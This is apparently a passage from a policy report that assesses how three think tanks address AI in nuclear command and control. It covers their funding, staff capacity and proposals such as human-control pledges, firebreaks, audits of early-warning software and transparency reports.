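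Richard Ponzio's global governance team looks at what international institutions could do about AI. *Prospects for Global Governance to Harness AI for Humanity*, by Ponzio, Nudhara Yusuf and Al Baker, describes a session at the 2023 Paris Peace Forum on sharing the benefits of AI and limiting its risks. Stimson held the session with the Doha Forum and a research institute in Qatar, and the speakers included a Microsoft vice president. Yusuf, also of Stimson, was the lead author of a chapter on AI and cyber governance in the report presented there.

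The Global Challenges Foundation funded a later Stimson Center policy brief, *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (2025). The brief connects two texts, on future generations and digital technology, that governments adopted at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future. Its main proposals are a Global AI Foresight Network and an Earth Stewardship Initiative. The network might help governments notice new risks earlier, but its members would know little about secret nuclear command systems.

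### A fellowship with Microsoft

The Strategic Foresight Hub's Responsible AI Fellowship is the Stimson program most clearly dedicated to AI. It began in 2023 and brings together people from developing countries who work in companies, universities and civil society. Fellows receive a stipend, take part in online discussions and produce essays and videos. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI supports the fellowship financially, according to the Stimson Center.

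Microsoft (2024) reports that the first class came from 14 countries, including Chile, Nigeria, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan. Mueller-Kaler conceived the partnership and leads it at Stimson. His colleague at the hub, Giulia Neaher, came from the Atlantic Council, where she had worked on responsible AI and international standards, according to AWIU's short biography, *Giulia Neaher*.

The fellowship's central argument is that AI systems from rich countries can work badly or cause harm elsewhere, so people in the importing countries should help shape them. An essay by Akintunde Agunbiade, a Nigerian technology lawyer, gives an example. Nigeria has laws meant to ensure that imported technology comes on fair terms and that Nigerians learn to use and develop it, but these laws do not account for the particular risks of AI. Intelligence agencies have bought tools such as a system that intercepts mobile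 phone traffic and uses speech recognition to find suspicious patterns. Broad national security exemptions leave many such tools largely free of oversight. Agunbiade wants compulsory impact assessments, especially when the state is the buyer.

This is useful, specific work that a nuclear analyst in Washington could not easily have done. But neither it nor the later publications on the Stimson Center's *Responsible AI Fellowship* page have much to do with nuclear weapons. The later publications cover subjects such as AI in courts, government efficiency in Thailand and digital change in Central Asia.

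Microsoft sells AI and also benefits from the fellows' advice. The fellows helped inform its plan for AI in India, and Microsoft cites the fellowship as one of the ways it gets feedback from around the world. Two of its employees, Hiwot Tesfaye and Max Scott, help run the program and belong to Stimson's Loomis Council. These ties call for some caution, but they do not show that the company influenced what fellows wrote. One of the essays Microsoft published argues that AI ethics should never displace human rights law, a position that does not especially suit a company with its own ethics principles. The money more plausibly affected which subjects Stimson covered. Microsoft had an obvious interest in how people in developing countries would use AI, and much less reason to pay for research on missile warning.

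### Twelve titles

In June 2026 the Stimson Center's AI Security page showed twelve recent items. The table counts each of them once, under its main program.

| Program | Items | Titles that mention AI | Titles that mention nuclear command |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Korea | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Cyber | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Converging Technologies and Global Security | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategic Foresight Hub | 2 | 2 | 0 |
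| Total | 12 | 7 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the items came from the Korea and cyber programs. The sample is small, and the five Korean items appeared in a row, perhaps because one project released several papers together. A list from another month could look quite different.

Titles are also an imperfect guide to content. *A Critical Juncture*, for instance, is on the list and contains Vestergaard's passage on nuclear weapons systems. Judging by title, the item closest to military command is Michael Barnhart's paper on how North Korea uses AI for cyber, economic and military purposes.

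The recent articles about India and Pakistan in the Stimson Center's emerging technology list are about cyber operations, although South Asia is a more likely place to find work on nuclear command, because both countries have nuclear weapons and Stimson runs a publication on the region, *South Asian Voices*. Haleema Saadia warned that cyber operations could create misperceptions in a future crisis and destabilize deterrence. Kashoon Leeza wrote about the danger of blaming the wrong attacker. These concerns are close to Klare's about cyberattacks on command systems, but neither article has AI as its stated subject.

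Stimson's nuclear programs do not fill the gap either. The nuclear security program works with private companies on stronger standards against nuclear terrorism. Its recent events included discussions of Ukraine and of a future without nuclear weapons, but none had AI in its title. Stimson's work on grand strategy also covers nuclear weapons policy. Its publications include *Gambling on Armageddon*, in which Geoff Wilson, Christopher Preble and Lucas Ruiz question the logic of US nuclear policy, and a memo by Robert Manning and Ferial Saeed on the global race for AI.

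Stimson therefore has people writing about nuclear policy and people writing about AI, sometimes in the same program. An article under another heading may well connect the two subjects, but Stimson probably has no sustained project on AI in nuclear command, since none appears in these lists.

### A broad technology or a new label

Scharre compared AI to electricity in his paper for the 2019 workshop. A think tank wouldn't be expected to put all its work on electricity in one department, and the same reasoning favors spreading AI work across programs, as Stimson does. A Korea specialist can judge what North Korea might do with AI better than a general AI expert can, and Agunbiade's essay required knowledge of Nigerian law. A central AI team might have missed both subjects or treated them superficially.

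The less flattering explanation is that Stimson applied the AI label to work already under way. Five of the twelve titles on the AI page do not mention AI and instead concern cyber deterrence, online scams, South Korean cybersecurity, Chinese influence operations and converging technologies in general. A web editor can add a topic label in seconds, and a broad label helps readers and potential funders find a paper.

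Both explanations are partly right. Without AI, the ledger tests in Vestergaard's program and most of the cyber program's work on accountability would go on almost unchanged, so these are the clearest cases of relabeling. Vestergaard's argument for "verify then trust" would be weaker, because one of its main premises is that convincing fakes are easy to make. The Microsoft fellowship, which brought in new people, money and subjects, would not exist, and the 2019 workshop would not have taken place.

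The disclosed funding for later work also helps explain why so little of it concerns nuclear command. Microsoft was interested in developing countries, Canada in the spread of dangerous weapons, and the Global Challenges Foundation in international governance. None of these funders was paying specifically for research on launch decisions.

A drawback of Stimson's approach is that no program is responsible for a problem that falls between several of them. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the NC3 primer, has a separate program on AI and nuclear command. In September 2026 it launched a center on technology and strategic stability that includes this work, according to its *Strategic Stability and Emerging Technologies*. A permanent program makes it easier to build expertise from one paper to the next.

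Stimson could address part of the problem with a joint project among its existing programs. Vestergaard's team knows how inspectors establish that evidence is genuine, and the cyber and South Asia researchers study false signals and misplaced blame in a crisis. Together they could examine how an Indian or Pakistani officer might confirm that a warning was real. The inspectors' methods would need considerable changes, because an inspector can take weeks to check a video file but the officer may have only a few minutes. Software would have to do much of the checking, so the officer would again be relying on a program.

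## What they recommend and whether it holds up

Of the three organizations, the Arms Control Association has the fullest set of proposals on AI and nuclear weapons. Kimball listed most of them in his September 2026 editorial. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), his July speech at the Vatican assembly, goes into more detail. The proposed treaty against "reckless integration" comes from the declaration of that assembly, which Pugwash helped organize. The Stimson Center appears to have no comparable list for nuclear command.

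### A formal pledge of human control

Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to promise formally, ideally in a binding agreement, that people will keep effective control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes have already come close, as the notes to Kimball's speech show. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such a decision. China and the United States jointly affirmed human control in November 2024. In May 2026 Russia reported to the treaty's review conference that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

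These promises differ in scope. "Informing" a decision includes early warning and intelligence, while the US-Chinese statement covers only the decision itself. The parties to a formal pledge would have to choose one version. They would also have to bring in countries outside the treaty. Su and colleagues found in 2025 that India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on the subject.

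A pledge would guard against a government deliberately handing the launch decision to software, but would do little about bad advice from software. Herbert Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that a leader whose only information comes from an automated system is still formally in the loop. Governments could publish an outline of who approves each step, but outsiders could not confirm that a secret system follows it.

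Some critics think the pledge addresses a danger that hardly exists. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives, and that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither had considered doing so. It places the real danger in arms racing, misperception and weapons that leave people less time to decide. This is a fair criticism of campaigns that concentrate on machine launch, but "never" is too strong. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, thinks Moscow wanted its semi-automatic "Dead Hand" system because it did not trust its own people to carry out a launch order, particularly after an attack on the leadership. Another government with the same fear might make the same choice. If most leaders don't want to delegate launch, they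 also give up very little by making the pledge.

A United Nations vote shows that the wording is not the only obstacle. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia among the opponents, and China abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Three of those four opponents had promised much the same thing in 2022. The resolution also refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may have put them off. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it feared a step toward global control of the technology.

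Some countries without nuclear weapons dislike the pledge for the opposite reason. Their officials have said in private that emphasizing human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues say these doubts explain why the United States removed the sentence on nuclear weapons from the 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking other countries' support.

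### A treaty against "reckless integration"

Kimball's speech contains two rules that could help define the undefined word "reckless." The first would bar any physical connection between launch authority and the AI programs that assist early warning and launch systems, so that a software fault could not set off a launch. The second would bar militaries from using AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new targets once a nuclear war had begun.

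Lin concludes that any international limit on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but AI development takes place indoors, much of it in civilian companies. An inspector cannot tell what a computer does without examining the code running on it, and a government could easily disguise that code's purpose. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), his slides for Pugwash's Hiroshima conference, Lin adds that Russia and Western countries disagree about what counts as AI.

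His argument also applies to the rule on physical separation, although wiring is easier to inspect than code. An inspector might confirm that one cable is missing but could not rule out another connection. No nuclear state is likely to let a rival search its command centers.

Participants in the Pugwash workshop in Rome offered a partial reply, arguing that governments need not wait for verification before agreeing on core norms. This argument holds up well for a ban on letting machines launch weapons, because each country has its own reasons to obey it.

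The reply is much weaker where cheating would bring an advantage. AI might help a navy find enemy missile submarines, and a country that honored a ban could lose its retaliatory force to one that did not. Pranay Vaddi, the senior White House official for arms control under Biden, told ChinaTalk that the United States would not want to give up that capability. Lin and the Rome participants are closer on norms than they first appear. In his slides, Lin includes commitments in principle to keep people in charge among the things governments might still achieve. He mainly rejects the hope that a treaty could protect one country from another's AI.

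A different objection to the rule on targeting is that it would forbid some useful work. Lin considers AI less risky for choosing targets in advance than for choosing them during an attack, because planners have time to check the result. Kimball would ban both. He worries that fast software could weaken human oversight of the plans as well as the final decision, and an error in a peacetime plan might go unnoticed for years. Even so, a ban limited to targeting during a war would cover the more dangerous use and win more support.

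Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants AI to do more. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), he argues that models should help planners predict how an enemy would react, with people still making the decisions. He imagines a model's forecast after a conventional American strike on a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan:

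- a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan
- a 20 percent chance of no response
- a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam
- a 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii

That adds up to a 12 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. A president might accept a 3 percent risk and refuse a 30 percent one, but there are no past cases to show which figure is right. Lin's slides rate AI as unlikely to give people more confidence in judgments of an enemy's intent. A model could still be valuable in peacetime if it suggested reactions planners had overlooked. In a crisis, its exact percentages would make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

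Other uses are easier to defend. McGuire expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and thinks a rule of "no AI in NC3" would be profoundly wrong. Lin suggests software that looks for possible problems, such as debt or drug misuse, among people with access to nuclear weapons and flags them for a human reviewer. Neither use would violate Kimball's two rules, so these are arguments against a blanket ban, which he doesn't propose.

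Governments could also regulate what forces do instead of what software they have. Su and colleagues suggest the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model. A modern version might require uncrewed vessels to stay a certain distance from missile submarines. The other side could often see violations at the surface, but detecting them underwater would be harder.

### Automated firebreaks

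In a simple version of Kimball's firebreak, a warning program could display an alert but not pass data to the system that writes launch orders. An officer would have to enter the order separately, and a second system would reject it unless a person supplied an authentication code. Nuclear states already use a related device, the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming certain weapons without the correct code.

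The firebreak would stop a fault or an intruder from turning a false alert directly into an order, but it would not help if the alert convinced the president. Any military could test its own firebreak by sending it false orders and counting how many got through. A rival would have to take the results on trust, but the firebreak would still protect the country that installed it. Lin recommends this kind of self-restraint because it does not depend on anyone else's promise.

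Deciding where to put the barrier is harder. Lin imagines an AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the same satellites also support nuclear forces, the enemy could see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. No AI in this example is part of nuclear command, so a firebreak inside NC3 would not address the problem. Lin gives a more concrete example in his slides. In February 2008 a US Navy ship used a missile-defense interceptor against a satellite after a software change and the addition of some instruments. The ship's Aegis combat system is highly automated, and its manufacturer is adding AI. China might therefore mistake a defensive launch by such a ship for an attack on its satellites.

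Firebreaks would need to cover conventional systems like these, where a delay does more harm. A ship under missile attack may not have the few seconds that a president can usually spare to authenticate a nuclear order. The Firebreaks project could usefully test which conventional actions are dangerous enough to justify the delay.

### Regular reporting

In his speech, Kimball proposed that nuclear-armed states regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools are in their command systems and what they have done to reduce the risks. This would address rivals' tendency to assume the worst and force each military to find out which tools it has. Other governments could not verify a report directly, but they could compare it with budgets, official testimony and the previous year's report.

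Recent American statements show why such reports could be useful. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon than uses such as intelligence analysis and office work. Both statements could be true, since the command also does a lot of data analysis, but an outsider cannot tell which tasks the commander meant.

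A report organized by task would be clearer. The preliminary assessment in Lin's slides could provide the categories. He asks six questions about AI in each part of nuclear command and control, and a "yes" means less risk.

| Task | Low stakes? | Similar commercial use? | Time for human review? | Can people check the output against facts? | Can operators work without the AI? | Can they contain a failure? |
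|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping control of the weapons day to day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Monitoring for attacks and other events | No | Yes | Yes | Usually | Depends | Depends |
| Sending and authenticating orders | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deciding on nuclear use | No | Yes, with reservations | No | No | No | No |

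Lin means this to start a discussion, and some of his answers are debatable. He concludes that a person has enough time to review the output of monitoring software, which is true of a daily satellite survey but much less so of a missile alert with minutes to impact. A good reporting form would list these two uses separately.

Governments will worry that the reports could guide a cyberattack. They could reduce that risk by naming the task and the safeguard but not the product or its location. Political opposition is a bigger obstacle. Kimball based the proposal on the UN resolution, which urged nuclear states to publish their policies on human control, and most of the states that would have to report voted against the resolution.

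### An audit of an early-warning tool

Kimball also asks for independent audits to make sure militaries follow best practices. Suppose a government buys a program that combines satellite and radar data and estimates the probability that an attack is under way. An audit could catch a badly calibrated model, a hidden dependence between sensors, or a screen that encourages officers to trust the program too much.

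False alarms are the easiest fault to measure. If the sensors record 10,000 harmless but suspicious events a year, such as fires and test launches, and the program mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, it will raise one false alarm a year on average. An auditor would need about 30,000 harmless events without a false alarm, or three years of data, to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher. Showing with the same confidence that false alarms would occur no more than once a decade would take 30 years of data, and the program would probably change long before then. The auditor could test for missed attacks only with simulations, because there are no recordings of a nuclear attack.

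Some errors would not show up in the sensor data. In November 1979, a training tape got into a working US warning computer and caused a false alarm. A realistic tape contains the same signals as a real attack, so Lin expects that an AI program would almost certainly have taken it for one. A more accurate model would not have helped, because someone had to look outside the data to find the mistake. An auditor should therefore load a similar tape during an unannounced exercise, isolated from live forces, and measure how long the officers take to call a radar station on a separate line.

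In its proposal for a risk assessment framework, the Federation of American Scientists recommends tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulated attacks on both the software and the people using it. It also wants the tests to use data relevant to the real job, which could be highly sensitive. A full audit might look like this:

| Test | Access the auditor needs | Skills |
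|---|---|---|
| Trace whether two "independent" warnings pass through the same software | System diagrams, code and supplier contracts | Software and radar engineering |
| Replay past events and simulated attacks | Classified sensor records and the exact version in use | Statistics and missile-warning experience |
| Load a training tape in an exercise | A copy of the warning center's system, its staff and their procedures | Exercise design and nuclear operations |
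| Give tired officers some wrong answers | Working crews and recordings of their decisions | Psychology of human-machine work |
| Try to corrupt the data or deceive the model | Training data and permission to attack a test copy | AI security |
| Repeat the main tests after an update | Advance notice from the supplier and authority to delay the change | All of the above |

No single agency has all of this. The federation recommends that US Strategic Command work with the Pentagon's AI office, its research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Together they have the clearances and most of the skills, but several of them also develop or use the technology. To make the audit independent, Congress could give a separate team of cleared specialists access to the same material and have the team report directly to the relevant committees.

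The audit could not certify the program as safe for every crisis, but it could give good reasons to reject it or limit its use. If both warnings depended on one program, for example, the military could keep the old radar display running beside the new tool. A rival government would learn little, because the auditors would work for the system's owner and most of their findings would be secret. Audits can therefore make a country's own systems safer, but they are a poor substitute for verification between rivals. The 2022 fail-safe review of US nuclear forces offers some precedent for domestic audits. Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover technical failures of AI models.

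### Less reliance on prompt retaliation

Kimball's last major proposal barely depends on AI. He wants nuclear states to move away from plans for rapid retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A country could give up rapid retaliation by accepting that it might lose its land-based missiles and relying on submarines to retaliate later, or by removing those missiles. Lin takes no position on removal, but he notes that a country without vulnerable missiles has no need to launch on an uncertain warning.

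This would reduce the danger from almost any false alarm, including the one the 1979 tape caused. It is also easier to check than most of the AI proposals. Satellites can detect empty silos, and inspectors could confirm that a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles. A promise to wait before retaliating would be impossible to verify if the missiles stayed ready to launch.

Governments have been moving the other way. Su and colleagues found that states with launch-on-warning policies seem to be holding to them more firmly. AI could give them more reason to do so if it made submarines easier to find. McGuire doubts that large submarines will reliably stay hidden over the next five to ten years, but Vaddi does not think submarines will become easy to find soon. If McGuire is right, a country that gave up its land-based missiles could be left relying on submarines that are also vulnerable.

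A less drastic approach is to limit weapons that shorten warning time. AI Frontiers would start with hypersonic missiles. Lin suggests banning anti-satellite weapons, weapons that strike the ground from space, and submarine-launched missiles that fly low, fast paths to their targets. Other countries can often observe tests of such weapons. AI Frontiers dismisses much of the debate about AI and nuclear launch, but its remedy has the same purpose as Kimball's, which is to give leaders more time. For an organization with limited resources, this is probably the most useful place to look for agreement with the skeptics.

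### Evidence of influence on policy

Governments have adopted some language close to what these organizations wanted. Shanahan and Kimball both cite the statement by Biden and Xi as evidence of a growing consensus. But Vaddi, who worked on the issue in government, told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." He still considered it a success because the same sentence appeared in both countries' accounts of the meeting.

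He and McGuire also trace that sentence to the 2021 recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Klare relied on too. McGuire, who had worked for the commission, moved to the White House that year and suggested that the government rule out AI for those decisions. Pentagon officials thought the idea was odd, but the commitment went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy. Britain and France adopted versions of it, and American officials spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China.

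This is good evidence of influence, because a named person took the idea from one institution to the next. The two men don't mention the Arms Control Association, Pugwash or Stimson, though Vaddi says think tanks and academics had been discussing AI for several years before the 2022 review. Klare's April 2020 article was part of that discussion, so it may have helped make the idea familiar, but nothing in the two men's account connects it to the commission's recommendation.

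The timing of a recommendation can easily mislead readers about its influence. Two other analysts, Scharre and Depp, argued for a US-Chinese commitment in an article published in 2024, the year Biden and Xi made one. By Vaddi's account, American officials were already working toward a commitment, so the article might have strengthened their case but could not have started the effort.

The connection to Congress is closer. Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi thinks this could also cover the commanders who execute an order. In 2024 the Arms Control Association had urged senators to adopt Markey's amendment on keeping a human in the loop. Direct lobbying on the same subject is better evidence of influence than a similar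 date. But the enacted wording is different, and Congress also encouraged AI in decision support. Members had already introduced a bill against autonomous nuclear launch in 2023, and the Pentagon had its own policy from 2022. The association may have helped to build support, but a credible claim would need an account from someone who drafted the section, or a draft showing that the association's wording was added to the text.

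The evidence for the 2026 talks is weaker. In his September editorial, Kimball asked Trump and Xi to open high-level talks that month on nuclear risks and rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The two leaders then agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House emphasized that they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The channel could eventually serve Kimball's purpose, but it is a general channel on AI safety, not the nuclear talks he requested. Officials also usually prepare such summits over many weeks, so an editorial from the same month is unlikely to have put the subject on the agenda.

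After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, so this is broader, but being "involved" may require less than being in control. Pugwash had sent its delegation to the Linhu lecture series two months earlier, and again only the timing suggests a connection. Bessent's description includes none of the more distinctive proposals, such as firebreaks, audits or regular reports. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

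## How much capacity they built

An audit of early-warning software would need engineers, statisticians and people who have worked in missile warning. None of the three organizations appears to employ such a team. They mainly write, lobby and hold meetings, so they may not need one, but they do need enough knowledge to do that work well. Six tests help to compare what each has built:

- how much money funders have set aside for its AI work
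- whether named employees have AI duties
- whether those employees have technical training, such as a computer science degree or experience building AI systems
- whether it does original research on AI or mainly holds meetings and publishes commentary
- whether it can reach AI developers and government officials
- whether the AI work would continue after the current grant ends

Most of the evidence comes from tax filings, grant records and staff pages. Staff pages list job titles but not how people divide their time, so some answers are estimates or remain unknown.

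### Why one year's revenue can mislead

Most tax-exempt organizations in the United States must report their income, spending and senior staff pay each year on Form 990, though very small ones may use a shorter version. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Arms Control Association*, ProPublica's *Henry L Stimson Center* and Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes tax data.

| Organization | Tax year | Revenue | Spending | People |
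|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Arms Control Association | To June 2025 | $1,490,547 | $1,689,329 | 10 staff in September 2026 |
| US Pugwash | 2024 | $40,100 | $22,875 | One paid officer, 5 hours a week |
| Stimson Center | 2024 | $14,861,548 | $13,743,006 | 76 employees in December 2025 |

Stimson spends about eight times as much as the Arms Control Association. The Pugwash figures cover only the American affiliate, which paid its treasurer $6,000 in 2024 and gave $10,000 to the international workshop program. The budget of the international organization, which runs the AI meetings, is unknown.

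Revenue is a poor measure of capacity because some organizations record several years of funding in a single year. According to the Stimson Center's *Funding & Finances*, Stimson counts a multi-year commitment in the year the donor makes it. If a foundation promised $3 million in December for the next three years, Stimson's revenue would rise by $3 million that year, and Stimson would spend the money in the following years without recording any new income from the grant.

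This probably explains much of the variation in Stimson's past figures. In 2018 it took in $3.4 million more than it spent. In 2019 its revenue fell by 31 percent and its spending rose by 31 percent, which left a deficit of $2.1 million, and in 2020 it had a deficit of $1.5 million. Over the three years, total revenue and total spending were within about $250,000 of each other, so the figures for 2018 or 2019 alone would be misleading.

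US Pugwash may soon provide a more extreme example. Its $500,000 grant from Carnegie, awarded on December 11, 2025, is more than 12 times its 2024 revenue. If US Pugwash counts the whole grant as 2025 revenue, it will report a large increase for a year in which it had less than three weeks to spend the money. It would also have to file the full Form 990, which would give outsiders more detail.

The association's fiscal year ends in June, so its latest filing doesn't include the Firebreaks grant of September 2025. If the association records all $500,000 at once, its revenue could rise by about a third the next year and then drop, even while the project continues as planned. Spending is a better guide to what an organization can do, though it may include money passed on to partners.

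The association has spent more than it took in for four fiscal years in a row, by a total of about $465,000. It ran a larger combined deficit, about $773,000, in the two years to June 2016, and recovered. In June 2025 it had net assets of $1.3 million, about nine months of spending. Donors may have restricted the use of some of that, but the association doesn't seem to be in immediate danger.

### How much of the money is for AI

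Firebreaks brings in $250,000 a year, which is 15 percent of the association's latest annual spending. If the three partners split the grant equally, the association's share would be about 5 percent of its spending. The real figure is probably between the two.

The association may spend more than that on AI, because its general support from Carnegie Corporation of New York also covers risks from emerging technologies. Some of that money could pay for articles or staff time on AI, but the amount is unknown.

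Firebreaks is a large project by the association's standards. The Prospect Hill Foundation's *2024 Grants* lists $75,000 in general support for the association, less than a third of what Firebreaks brings in each year.

We can't calculate what share of its budget Stimson spends on AI because the size of Microsoft's contribution to the Responsible AI Fellowship is unknown. Stimson would have to spend about $2 million a year on AI to reach 15 percent, and a grant of $100,000 would be less than 1 percent. Stimson could therefore have the largest AI program of the three while spending a much smaller share of its budget on AI than the association does.

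Pugwash has no known grant specifically for AI. Carnegie Corporation of New York classifies its award to US Pugwash as general support, although the grant description mentions threats from "advanced technologies". The MacArthur Foundation's *U.S. Pugwash* lists another recent grant, of $45,000, for young people to attend a conference in Japan. Half of the Carnegie award would be more than ten times what US Pugwash spent in 2024, so a percentage of that year's spending would be meaningless.

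### The people responsible

The Arms Control Association lists ten staff members, and none has AI in their job title. Four handle operations, finance or design. Xiaodon Liang, who speaks for the association on Firebreaks, also covers several other subjects. Michael Klare and Matthew Sharp are senior visiting fellows, so Sharp was affiliated with the association when he served as a panelist at the September 2026 briefing on AI.

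The grant has not visibly increased the association's staff. Intellispect reports that the association's filing for the year to June 2023 listed 11 employees, and an older version of its staff page, from after February 2024, lists 12. Salaries other than Kimball's fell by almost half in the year to June 2025, but total spending fell by only 7 percent, so the association may have reported some pay under another heading.

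The Stimson Center has more people working on AI. Giulia Neaher, a research analyst for the Responsible AI Fellowship, is the only person on its April 2026 staff list with AI in her title. Julian Mueller-Kaler leads the fellowship and is also the center's chief of staff. Cindy Vestergaard leads the program on converging technologies. Several others, including Allison Pytlak and Richard Ponzio, occasionally write about AI.

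Pugwash relies on its one fellow, Nicolas Ayala Arboleda. According to Pugwash, he previously spent several years in the leadership of its international student and youth organization, so he should know its network well. Pugwash has also hired Chiara Fargnoli as a program coordinator. Pugwash works mainly through meetings, which she can help organize, but her post isn't specifically about AI.

None of these people is known to have trained as an AI engineer or built an AI system. Liang, Vestergaard and Ayala Arboleda all trained mainly in politics or international relations. Neaher's background is in policy, though she has researched open-source software security and technical standards, according to her Stimson Center biography. Two of Pugwash's leaders, Karen Hallberg and Götz Neuneck, are physicists, which should help them follow technical arguments but does not replace experience with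 current AI models.

The association could also reach scientists through Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour, one of its ten staff members, who works for the Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction. Many physicists know statistics and programming, and some could review a technical article or help design an exercise. There is no public evidence that the association has asked them to do this for Firebreaks.

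### Results of the six tests

| Test | Arms Control Association | Pugwash | Stimson Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money set aside for AI | $500,000 over two years, shared with two partners | None known | Microsoft supports a fellowship; amount unknown |
| AI money as a share of yearly spending | About 5 to 15 percent | Unknown | Unknown |
| Named staff with AI duties | One; share of his time unknown | One, with two projects | At least three; share of their time unknown |
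| Technical training in AI | None known | None known; two leaders are physicists | None known |
| Original research on AI | Expert workshops and commentary; exercises planned but no results published | Mostly meetings; a student study of universities and autonomous weapons | Policy memos, essays and event reports; no known tests of AI systems |
| Access to developers | Through the Berkeley lab and shared events | Industry specialists attended the Rome meetings | Microsoft staff help run the fellowship |
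| Access to officials | Congress and former officials | Some serving officials and foreign contacts | Governments have commissioned work and attended meetings |
| Likely to outlast the current grant | Articles, yes; exercises, doubtful | Meetings, probably; the fellow's post, unknown | Policy writing, probably; the fellowship, unknown |

All three organizations do best on the test of access, though some of the evidence overlaps. Kimball sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapons systems with Jason Pruet of OpenAI at the July 2026 assembly near Rome, according to the Arms Control Association. Pugwash helped organize the event. Sharing a panel can lead to a useful phone call later, but it does not let anyone inspect a model or learn what a company has sold to the military.

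Stimson's relationship with Microsoft is closer and more regular, but contacts in Microsoft's responsible AI office may know little about missile warning.

Original research is the weakest area. The association's planned exercises could produce new evidence about how former officials respond to a safeguard. Stimson has shown that it can organize technical work by testing ledgers for nuclear safeguards, but those were not tests of AI. The student study is research, but it examines what universities do rather than how an AI system performs.

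### Whether the work would last

If the current terms hold, the association's general support from Carnegie will end around June 2027, the Firebreaks grant around September, and the US Pugwash grant in December. The association will therefore need to renew its general support around the same time that it looks for more money for AI.

Carnegie has regularly given the association grants since 2009, so another is quite likely. Even without special funding, the association could keep publishing outside authors on AI in its journal. Exercises with foreign partners would be harder to continue.

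US Pugwash's revenue fell 93 percent, from about $398,000 in 2019 to $26,000 in 2020, and stayed at about $50,000 or less through 2024. The loss of Carnegie funding probably explains the fall, though this is an inference because the tax data do not identify donors. A two-year Carnegie grant made in December 2017 would have ended in December 2019, and Carnegie's records list no other grant to US Pugwash until December 2025. The pandemic may also have reduced fundraising and travel in 2020, but it does not easily explain the low revenue over the next four years.

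The Carnegie-led group of foundations may fund follow-on work. Its May 2026 call allowed projects to build on existing work if they made "a meaningful advance in scope, reach, or approach", according to UC Santa Cruz. Under a similar rule, the Firebreaks partners could not simply ask for two more years of the same exercises. They could, for example, propose to run the exercises in another nuclear-armed country or to work with serving officers to test the measures that survived the first round.

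Stimson is better able to survive the loss of one grant because it has many programs and funders, but the loss could still close an individual project. If Microsoft stopped supporting the fellowship, Stimson would have to find another sponsor or use general funds that could otherwise go to other programs.

### Two similar organizations

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has gone further in building an AI staff. It has a director of AI and emerging technology policy and ran a funded series on AI and global risks, including nuclear weapons. It also advertised for a *Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy* to work under the director, with a salary of $75,000 to $90,000. The job included research, briefing policymakers and helping with a fellowship on AI safety policy, and might also involve projects on AI and nuclear weapons.

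Some of FAS's work required a close look at AI systems or at what companies say about them. It analyzed AI companies' plans for handling dangerous capabilities, known as preparedness frameworks, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also published a detailed report on the performance and bias of facial recognition systems. None of the three organizations has an equivalent public record.

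FAS required applicants for the manager post to have at least five years of relevant experience and to understand the methods and limits of technical research. They did not have to be engineers, and hands-on experience with AI was preferred but not required. The post was for one year, with renewal dependent on money and the organization's needs, so FAS has more AI staff but has not solved the problem of temporary funding.

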